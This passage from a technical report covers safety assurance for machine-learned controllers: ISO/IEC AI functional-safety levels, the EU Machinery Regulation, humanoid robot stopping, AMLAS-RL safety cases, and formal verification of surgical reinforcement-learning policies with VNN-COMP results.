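- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act.
- **Level D:** the AI is outside the function and cannot affect it, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently.

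The packing policy is therefore at Level C or D, depending on whether it can change the demands on the stop. The report allows learning during operation only at Level D.

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They cover Class II only partly, but additional methods can fill the gaps. For Class III, the report identifies no methods that would reduce the risk enough for use at Levels A to C. According to the report, deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, even if the software library that runs them is in Class I. A proof about the trained network could be one of the additional methods that Class II needs, if engineers can state the property precisely.

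A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, the project is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page on Part 1, the requirements will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and the use of AI to design or verify safety functions. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

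### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the safety function. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern machine learning. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and the other is machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the third party assesses only the built-in systems.

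The third party is a notified body, as it is for medical devices. It can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. By contrast, the maker of a conventional device for detecting people can assess it without a notified body if the device follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are those the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. The packing robot's policy would not trigger third-party assessment, because the scanner and brakes ensure the safety function.

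The Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance website, takes a broad view in which a network that stopped learning before sale still counts, because its behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, most machine-learning components that ensure safety functions would need assessment by a notified body. The Regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network has no such evolution. A manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function cannot be sure which reading an authority will adopt.

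Annex III includes several safety requirements for self-evolving control systems. The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

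The limit on movement is close to a formal property. An engineer could write it as "the gripper's position is always inside region R" and prove it for a model of the arm. "Defined task" is much harder to formalise. A robot that should stack boxes but not throw them can go outside its defined task without leaving region R.

The Digital Omnibus on AI moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so the technical requirements for high-risk AI will apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation. Medical-device makers sought the same change but did not get it. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that manufacturers should in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act,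 but that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Standards for arms, service robots and humanoids

Robot standards turn these general duties into detailed requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots themselves in Part 1 and their installation alongside tools, conveyors and people in Part 2. The 2011 edition set performance level d, or SIL 2, as the default for the safety-related parts of a robot's control system.

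The new Part 2 also incorporates an earlier specification on robots that share space with people, according to *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, a page on the anonymous website Humanoid Liability. That specification limits the force and pressure of contact with a person. The revised standard refers to "collaborative applications" instead of collaborative robots, which is sensible because the same arm may be safe holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife.

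ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry, such as those that help people at home. Neither ISO 13482 nor ISO 10218 fits a humanoid that carries boxes around a warehouse. According to BSI's notice of a proposed new standard, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot moving about, ISO 13482 does not apply in industry, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots also excludes balancing robots.

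The proposed standard is now ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will cover robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out medical robots and robots that a person steers continuously. A humanoid on a hospital ward would therefore be outside its scope.

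By mid-2026 the document was a committee draft under consultation. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion in 2028. Humanoid Liability estimates 2027. DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the document as a European standard.

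### Why cutting the power fails for a balancing robot

A protective stop requires a safe state that the machine can reach without further control. An arm with its brakes on is in such a state, but a standing humanoid is not, because it falls when its power is cut. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules of potential energy, as much as a 10-kilogram weight held 6.3 metres up. The fall releases most of this energy.

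Locking the joints does not help, because the robot then tips over like a pole. If θ₀ is its lean when the joints lock, the lean after t seconds is roughly

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, L is the height of the centre of mass, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows exponentially. The formula holds for small angles and a robot that is not already swaying. With L = 0.9 metres, a lean of 1 degree becomes 10 degrees in about 0.9 seconds. A person standing beside the robot has little time to move away.

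The Machinery Regulation leaves some room for a different kind of stop. It does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk, and it allows the stop to trigger protective movements, such as kneeling. But it requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation and that machinery be stable enough not to fall. Where the state of the art makes full compliance impossible, the manufacturer must come as close as it can.

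The robot takes a second or two to kneel, and during that time it needs power, working sensors and a balance controller. The controller is therefore part of the safety function. Lundteigen notes that any control function that must run continuously to maintain safety falls within the scope of functional safety. Many legged robots now balance with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Such a policy would be at Level A in the ISO/IEC report, where a Class III network has no accepted route to approval.

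Manufacturers can instead keep people farther away than the robot can fall, but then the robot cannot work beside them. They can also write a conventional controller that takes over from the policy and makes the robot kneel, but they would have to show that it succeeds from every position in which the policy might leave the robot, including mid-stride with a heavy box. Such success is a property of the closed loop, and testing can cover only a sample of the positions.

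### Certification credit for proof in aviation

Aviation has gone further than robotics in accepting proof as evidence. DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its most demanding level corresponds to about one failure in a billion hours, according to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). That is the strict end of SIL 4 and far beyond what testing can demonstrate. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets developers use formal proof in place of some of the reviews and tests that DO-178C requires.

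DO-333 requires the developer to show that the method is sound, justify every assumption behind the proof and show that the proved properties fully cover the requirements. Some testing on the actual hardware is still necessary, because a proof about a program does not show that the processor runs it correctly. DO-333 would not fully solve the problem for a learned controller, because DO-178C expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and a network's weights make this as difficult as they do under IEC 62304.

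ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 have no counterpart to DO-333. The nearest equivalent for a robot maker is IEC 61508-3, which recommends formal proof but has no comparable scheme for deciding which tests a proof can replace. In 1993, two specialists, Bowen and Stavridou, admitted that they did not know how to combine the assurance from formal methods with measurements from other techniques. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) quotes this admission and asks whether the problem remains. It largely does for robots, since a manufacturer that proves a property of its balance controller has to justify to its assessor, case by case, how much testing the proof makes unnecessary.

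## How a safety case for a learned controller is built

A manufacturer that has proved something about its controller still has to persuade an assessor that the proof matters for safety. It makes this argument in a safety case, which covers one system in one use and one environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation. The claim at the top might be "the control system is acceptably safe to operate". Narrower claims, such as "every identified hazard has been dealt with", support it, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report or a verifier's result. The tree also records assumptions that the argument does not establish. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a standard example in which one assumption is "All hazards have been identified".

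### An argument for systems that keep learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents an early tree of this kind for reinforcement learning. Its top claim rests on four others: the system's present configuration is safe, it can reconfigure itself safely as it learns, if it cannot, it can move safely to a fail-safe state, and that state is safe. The paper proposes only the structure and leaves the evidence to later work.

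Conventional safety engineering, which Bragg and Habli call Safety-I, relies on engineers to predict failures and design constraints against them. Bragg and Habli doubted that engineers could do this for a system that keeps learning, and so changing its behaviour, while in use. They preferred Safety-II, in which safety comes from the system's ability to adapt to situations that nobody predicted. In this view, tight constraints can do harm because they may stop the system from learning the safest action. But when a system changes its own behaviour, evidence collected before the change may no longer be valid, and the Machinery Regulation restricts such changes.

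The argument is simpler if engineers freeze the policy before sale. The claim about safe reconfiguration then matters only when the manufacturer retrains the policy, a case FDA's change control plans cover. The fail-safe claims still apply, and they are hard to support for a humanoid robot that falls over when it loses power.

### Six stages, adapted for reinforcement learning

The University of York's method for building such arguments is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is written mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that the method has since been used in healthcare,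 cars and aerospace. Researchers have also carried out a safety assurance of the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning policy for treating sepsis.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) adapts the method into AMLAS-RL. At each stage, developers add their own evidence to a ready-made part of the safety argument. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one.

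| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Change for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Requirements allocated to the learned component | None |
| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | They cover sequences of actions |
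| 3. Data management | The stage 2 requirements | Data requirements and their justification; plans for training, internal testing and verification | Plans take the place of fixed datasets |
| 4. Model learning | The stage 2 requirements; training and internal test plans | The policy, a development log and internal test results | The log records the reward function |
| 5. Model verification | The stage 2 requirements, the verification plan and the policy | Verification results and a log | Tests look for failures that the reward may hide |
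| 6. Deployment | System requirements and descriptions, the policy and operational scenarios | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log covers sequences of states |

Stage 2 changes because a policy's actions usually cannot be judged one at a time. A tester can judge a single output of a pedestrian detector by checking whether the box it draws fits the pedestrian, but usually has to see where a robot's left turn leads before judging it. The requirements for a policy therefore describe whole journeys, and when the policy controls the entire vehicle, they are the same as the requirements for the vehicle.

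At stage 3, a supervised-learning team collects data and splits it into training and test sets. A reinforcement learning policy generates its own data by acting, so the team has to plan its training instead, including which simulator to use and when a training run ends. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating environment and supply inputs like those the deployed system will receive. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that this stage overlaps with stage 4, because the reward chosen there influences which states the policy explores and therefore the data it learns from.

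A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who can see the verification data tend to fix those particular cases instead of making the network generalize better.

### The delivery vehicle

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated vehicle that carries goods to a destination. The destination, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones are in random positions. The vehicle has 16 range sensors for each of these three kinds of object. Its policy takes the 48 sensor readings and steers by setting the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

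At stage 1, the team used a HAZOP, a structured review of how a system could deviate from what its designers intended. It found that a total of about 20 timesteps in unsafe zones could put the goods at substantial risk. The team set three requirements:

- **SR1:** the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2:** it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
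- **SR3:** it hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

These needed no translation at stage 2, because the policy has full control of the vehicle. The stage 3 plans called for an initial 500 training runs, 1,000 internal test runs, and verification with 500 random runs plus 250 that start close to the obstacle.

At stage 4, the developers trained two networks together. One learned to predict how much reward each action would eventually bring, and the other, which became the policy, learned to choose actions with high predicted reward. The vehicle received reward for getting closer to the goal. The intended penalties were 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision, so a collision carried the same penalty as 100 timesteps in a zone. The 21st timestep in a zone, which breaks SR2, carried the same penalty as the first.

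| | Requirement | Internal tests | Random verification runs | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 in a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed the internal tests, the random verification runs and model checking. But Imrie and colleagues concluded that it failed SR1 and SR2 when the vehicle started near the obstacle, and they advised returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The vehicle never qualified for stage 6, where the team would have tested it as part of the whole delivery and logged the actions leading up to each failure. If failures persisted, they might have added a shield that overrides dangerous commands.

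The separate verification plan found a problem near the obstacle that the internal tests had missed. But the developers now know what the verification team looked for, so a second round would need new tests to stay independent.

The verdict on SR1 is less certain than it appears in the table. The vehicle reached the goal in 144 of the 250 runs that started near the obstacle, and it needed 150 to pass. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 51% to 64%, which includes the required 60%. The pass in the internal tests is equally uncertain, because its interval of about 57% to 63% also includes 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, the team would need roughly 40,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that it was above 60%.

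SR2 limits the time each mission spends in unsafe zones, but the team compared that limit with an average across missions. If three-quarters of missions spent 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and the rest spent 47, the average would be 15.5, yet a quarter of all missions would break the limit. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle shows that some missions broke it, but the lower averages in the other columns do not show that every mission in any of those columns complied.

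In roughly the remaining third of the random verification runs, the vehicle neither arrived nor crashed, so it must have run out of energy. Successful missions in the internal tests ended with an average of 161 of the 250 energy units left, which suggests that many of the failed vehicles had got stuck or wandered rather than run short near the goal.

### What the model checker established

The model-checking column comes closest to a formal proof. The verification team built a Markov chain, which here is a Markov decision process whose actions are fixed by the policy. Each state recorded whether the vehicle was in an unsafe zone, had crashed or had arrived, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the zones. The team ran 5,000 trials to estimate the probabilities of moving between states. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculated the probability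 of reaching the goal.

PRISM's calculation applies to the chain, whose probabilities are estimates. Even a direct count of successes in 5,000 trials would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the 0.4 points by which the policy passed. The chain also leaves out direction, so a vehicle heading for the obstacle and one driving away from it can be in the same state despite very different chances of a crash. Imrie and colleagues say developers should check whether such a simplified model still captures the important elements of the system.

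PRISM could not have used this chain to check SR2 as written, because the chain's state does not record how long the vehicle has spent in unsafe zones. The team would have to add a counter for that time, just as a model of an insulin pump has to include active insulin. PRISM could then calculate the probability that the counter goes above 20.

### Proved properties and safety claims

A proved property is a mathematical statement about a model. A safety claim is about a real machine in use, and evidence can only support it to some degree. AMLAS links the two at stage 5, where developers can support each requirement with tests, formal verification or both. If they use formal verification, the argument needs three things:

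- the verifier's result, as evidence that the policy satisfies the formal property;
- a justification that the property captures what the requirement means;
- an argument that the formal model represents the policy accurately and that its assumptions about the system and environment are valid.

Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the last of these further in their guidance. For the vehicle, a verifier might prove that the policy never drives both wheels forward when the sensors place the obstacle directly ahead and within 0.3 metres. The proof would cover every such combination of the 48 inputs. To use the proof to support SR3, the team would also have to show that the sensors locate the obstacle correctly, that the vehicle can stop in the remaining distance and that it cannot hit the obstacle while turning.

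It is easy to make mistakes when translating a requirement into a formula. In the paper on the vehicle, the printed formulas swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a printing error, because the reported results fit the intended meaning. Such an absurd requirement would be easy to notice, but it is harder to spot when a limit on each mission has been replaced with an average.

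A correctly translated property can also depend on something outside the software. Yan and colleagues describe a robot that must drop a flag when it detects a dangerous gas. They formalise this as a rule that a "flag" signal must follow a "stop" signal, which represents the detection. A proof of the rule would still hold if the gas sensor were broken and the stop signal never came.

Yan and colleagues work with control software that engineers design as state machines, not with learned policies. Their tools turn structured requirements into formal properties, run the appropriate verifier and insert the result into the safety case. When the software changes, the tools can repeat these steps automatically unless the requirements have changed too. This would suit a manufacturer that regularly retrains a policy, if a verifier could handle the network. The tools ensure that every linked requirement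 has a result, but Yan and colleagues note that a complete safety case also needs adequate requirements.

### Hazards, simulators and acceptable limits

A proof cannot show that the list of hazards is complete, because it covers only the properties that someone has written down. Imrie and colleagues describe a vehicle that could meet SR1, SR2 and SR3 but learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, calls for more research into effective hazard analysis for AI. *Safe-ROS* (2025), on a nuclear inspection robot with a formally verified function that stops it near obstacles, notes that a full safety argument must also define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

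A safety case needs separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. Imrie and colleagues could say that their simulator captured the vehicle perfectly, because the vehicle existed only in the simulator. York researchers have also applied AMLAS to a physical robot arm trained by reinforcement learning to handle objects in the sealed gloveboxes used for radioactive material at nuclear sites. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) explain that the arm's safety case must include evidence on the accuracy of the physics engine and on how closely the simulated setup matches the real one. Their hazard analysis also assumed that objects would be disentangled before the arm handled them. A proof about the arm's policy could not show that the people or machines preparing the glovebox had done this. As of June 2025, the team had not yet completed a fuller application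 of AMLAS.

The risk limits also come from outside the proof. AMLAS takes the level of acceptable risk as an input and assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the learned component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing risk limits on the performance of existing systems, standards, and the views of experts and users. The vehicle's collision limit of 0.1 would let a vehicle that makes ten trips a day crash once a day on average. That might be tolerable in an empty storeroom but not on a hospital ward. Bragg and Habli ask whose values should decide how much risk is acceptable, since the people who benefit from a system may not be the ones it puts at risk.

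Even with an agreed limit, the manufacturer needs a failure rate to compare with it. Adelard warns that it may be very difficult to estimate how often an AI system will fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that the rate may change when developers retrain the system.

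## Surgical robots: proving what the network will not do

The easiest proofs to get for a learned controller are usually about the trained network alone, without a model of the patient or the robot. Researchers in Verona and Barcelona tried this with policies trained by reinforcement learning for two simulated surgical tasks, lifting tissue off a kidney and steering a camera through the colon. Each proof concerns a single decision and shows that the network will not choose a certain action when its readings are in a certain range.

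### Searching a box of inputs

A property of a network has two parts. The precondition gives a range for each input, such as 0.8 to 1 for one sensor and 0 to 0.6 for another. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per input. The postcondition is what must be true of the output at every point in the box. The verifier searches the box for a counterexample, a point where the output breaks the postcondition.

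Many policies choose from a short list of actions. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. "The robot never moves left here" then means that at every point in the box, some other action scores higher than "left".

### Intervals and splitting

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), so negative sums become zero. A network with two such units is enough to show the main difficulty:

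y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), with x₁ and x₂ both between 0 and 1.

Only one of the two terms can be positive at a time, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂ and never exceeds 1. Suppose a developer wants to prove that y ≤ 1.6.

Interval propagation calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The other unit's output has the same range, and adding the two gives a y between 0 and 2, which is too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval propagation can't rule this out because it treats the two outputs as independent.

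The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the box. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5 and x₂ − x₁ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, the two limits swap and y is again at most 1.5, so one split is enough to prove the property. Cutting both halves at x₂ = 0.5 gives four squares, and the bound in each is 1.

Splitting gets expensive as inputs are added. Halving every input once produces 4 boxes for two inputs but 65,536 for sixteen. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose, and they also use better bounds. One method, linear bound propagation, replaces each unit with straight lines above and below it. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so

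y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, and the verifier computes the exact answer without splitting. This rarely happens in larger networks, and the best tools combine such lines with splitting.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Instead of splitting the inputs, a verifier can split on whether each ReLU unit is on or off. A unit that is on passes its sum through, and a unit that is off outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods settle the question quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

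No known method always avoids this kind of growth. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because anyone given the right on/off pattern can quickly confirm that it contains a counterexample. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one.

To prove that verification is hard, it is enough to translate one NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit relu(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network has one such unit per clause, and the sum of their outputs is the number of failed clauses. The term a − relu(2a − 1) rules out values between 0 and 1, because it is zero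 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. A second sum adds up these terms for all the variables. The property "no input makes both sums zero" is true exactly when the 3-SAT problem has no solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, along with every other problem in NP.

This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven competing verifiers solved all 100.

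### Lifting tissue off a kidney

To remove a kidney tumour, a surgeon first has to lift away the fat that covers it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to do this with a simulated arm of the da Vinci surgical robot. The policy receives the state of the gripper, the positions of the instrument's tip and its current target, and the distance between them. At each step it moves the tip half a millimetre forwards or backwards along each axis, or holds it still.

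The team defined a safe workspace that keeps the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They turned its limits into eleven properties, five for the approach and six for the lift. Each property in effect requires that the policy not prefer a move that would take the tip past a particular limit. The team trained one version of the policy with a penalty that subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the tip left the workspace or the arm touched an organ, and another version without it.

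The verifier computes a range for each action's score. If the highest possible score of the forbidden action is below the lowest possible score of an alternative, that part of the box is safe. If the forbidden action always scores higher, that part fails. If the ranges overlap, the verifier splits the box and tries again. It adds up the volume of all the parts that fail, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. This volume, as a share of the whole box, is the violation rate. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced it as a measure of safety.

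| Workspace limit | Violation rate with penalty | Violation rate without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x limit (towards the spine) | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, lower z limit | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z limit | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| Lift, lower y limit | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Average of all eleven limits | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty barely reduced performance, since both policies exposed about the same share of the tumour. But the average of 3.07% is misleading, because all of the penalised policy's failures come from two limits, and on the side of the spine it fails in almost a quarter of the box.

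The penalty also worked only after enough training. Halfway through training, the penalised policy's violation rate averaged 39.3%, higher than with no penalty. Another policy, penalised for only three of the approach limits, stayed within those three but violated the upper z limit everywhere in its box.

### Is the violation rate a probability?

Pore and colleagues describe the violation rate as an upper bound on the probability of violating the properties. In general it is not. The rate gives every point in the box equal weight, whereas the robot's own movements determine which states occur. Suppose the failing region fills 3% of the box but lies across the usual route to the tumour, so that 40% of the policy's decisions fall inside it. Then 40% of the decisions are unsafe. A valid bound would be

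probability of violation ≤ M × violation rate,

where M is how many times more likely the most common states are than they would be if all states were equally likely. In this example M is at least 13. Without a value for M, the rate does not limit the probability at all.

The states in the study were very unevenly spread. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the tip's y coordinate and its distance from the target stayed close to a straight line. Most of the failing states lay away from that line, and the penalised policy rarely reached them. Its true failure frequency was therefore probably below 3%, though this estimate is based on the simulated runs rather than the violation rate.

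The box also includes impossible states. The positions of the tip and the target determine the distance between them, but the box lets all three vary independently, so it includes states in which the tip is exactly at its target and also far away from it. Leaving the gripper aside, the network has seven inputs, but the possible states form a six-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the seven-dimensional space. The violation rate is therefore almost entirely a measure of behaviour on inputs that a working robot would never produce.

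Even a correct probability would apply to a single decision, not to a whole operation. If each decision had an independent 3.07% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe decision in 100 would be about 96%.

A rate of exactly zero is an ordinary proof that no point in the box fails, so the probability of a violation there is zero however the robot moves. Nine of the penalised policy's eleven rates were 0.0%, and if those zeros are exact and not rounded, they are the strongest result in the study. The other rates are still useful for comparing policies and finding the regions where they fail.

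### Steering through the colon

Two years later, an overlapping team accepted only policies with no violations. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) simulated a capsule 36 millimetres long with a camera at the front. It travels at 3 millimetres a second through deformable models built from CT scans of real colons. The main danger is that the capsule steers into the colon wall and perforates it. A wall close to the camera reflects a lot of light, so it looks bright in the image.

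The team reduced each image to a 4 by 4 grid of average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gave the network only sixteen inputs, which made verification much easier. The network's five outputs are to turn up, down, left or right, or to keep straight. There are four properties, one for each side of the image. The one for the top is that the network must not choose "up" when all four squares in the top row are between 0.8 and 1 and the other twelve are between 0 and 0.6.

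Ordinary training gave a reward of 10 for reaching the end of the colon and a penalty of 0.01 for touching the wall. Constrained training also counted each timestep of wall contact as a cost of 1 and tried to keep the expected total below 500. The team trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points on the hardest of four colon models. For each method, they kept the 300 policies that succeeded most often with the fewest collisions and ran the VeriNet verifier on them.

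| | Ordinary training (300 policies) | Constrained training (300 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Can turn up towards a bright top row | 300 | 221 |
| Can turn down towards a bright bottom row | 246 | 198 |
| Can turn left towards a bright left column | 80 | 53 |
| Can turn right towards a bright right column | 167 | 161 |
| Satisfies all four properties | 0 | 3 |

Policies from both methods reached the end of every colon in every trial, so the success rate did not show these differences. Constrained training helped, but 99% of its policies still failed at least one property. If failures on the four sides had been independent, about ten constrained policies would have passed. Only three did, which suggests that policies safe on one side tended to be unsafe on another. One of the three took a shorter path than the ordinary policy in three of the four colons, so safety did not necessarily make the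 capsule slower.

When the best of 300 policies is chosen by testing, the one with the fewest failures may just have been lucky. Choosing by proof avoids this problem, because a policy that a verifier has proved safe satisfies the property no matter how many others failed.

The verifier also showed that some of the ordinary policies were fragile. For one of them, it found an image with a bright top row for which the network chose "up", turning the capsule towards the wall. Changing the sixth of the sixteen brightness values by 0.18 made the network choose a safe action instead, even though that square is in the second row, outside the bright area. A tester would have found this only by trying a very particular combination of values.

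### What the colonoscopy proofs leave out

The three policies provably follow four rules about image brightness, none of which mentions touching or perforating the colon wall. Treating a bright area as a nearby wall relies on assumptions about lighting and anatomy that the proof does not cover. For example, a weaker lamp might leave a nearby wall below the 0.8 threshold. Corsi and colleagues left changes in lighting, fluids, polyps and movements of the colon to future work.

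The rules also apply only to images that fit the ranges exactly. If one square in the top row has a brightness of 0.79, or one of the others has 0.65, no rule restricts the network's action. Nor does any rule apply when the wall is in a corner of the image and brightens two sides at once. Each rule forbids only one action, so the policy may keep straight when the top row is bright. The capsule moves forward whichever action the policy takes, and whether it misses the wall depends on the closed loop.

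All of these tests took place in simulation, which is normal for the field. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 220 studies of reinforcement learning and related methods published up to March 2026. None reported a reinforcement learning policy operating autonomously inside a living person. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests designed around regulation. In the seven studies that compared the same task in simulation and on a physical robot, the success rate on the physical robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher than in simulation to 50 points lower.

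Surgical robots on the market have little autonomy. Shahid and colleagues cite a review that rated the autonomy of 49 robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023, on a scale from 0 (none) to 5 (full). It placed 86% of them at Level 1, where the robot only assists the surgeon, and three at Level 3, the highest level any reached.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Researchers are now developing surgical policies that take in whole camera images and written instructions, which means far more than sixteen inputs. The best guide to what verifiers can handle is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one incurred a 150-point penalty. The winner, as in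 2025, was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Two researchers built the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. The detailed results from 2025 show that a network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify.

| Test set | Parameters | Inputs | Problems α,β-CROWN solved in 2025 |
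|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG16 problems. Some of those problems let only a single pixel vary, so the range of inputs to check was tiny. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their test set excluded easy problems. Verification of small networks has improved substantially. The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but in 2025 three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

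A ReLU policy with sixteen inputs is therefore a realistic target for current verifiers. A policy that works directly from camera images is much harder to verify, and the image results above are of little help. Most of them concern small changes to a particular picture, whereas a surgical property would have to cover every picture in which the wall is close, and nobody has a simple box that contains exactly those pictures.

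Verifiers can also be wrong. One 2025 test set consisted of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. A manufacturer that puts a verifier's result in a safety case should therefore also show that the verifier is sound, or at least repeat the proof with a different verifier.

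### Training networks that are easier to verify

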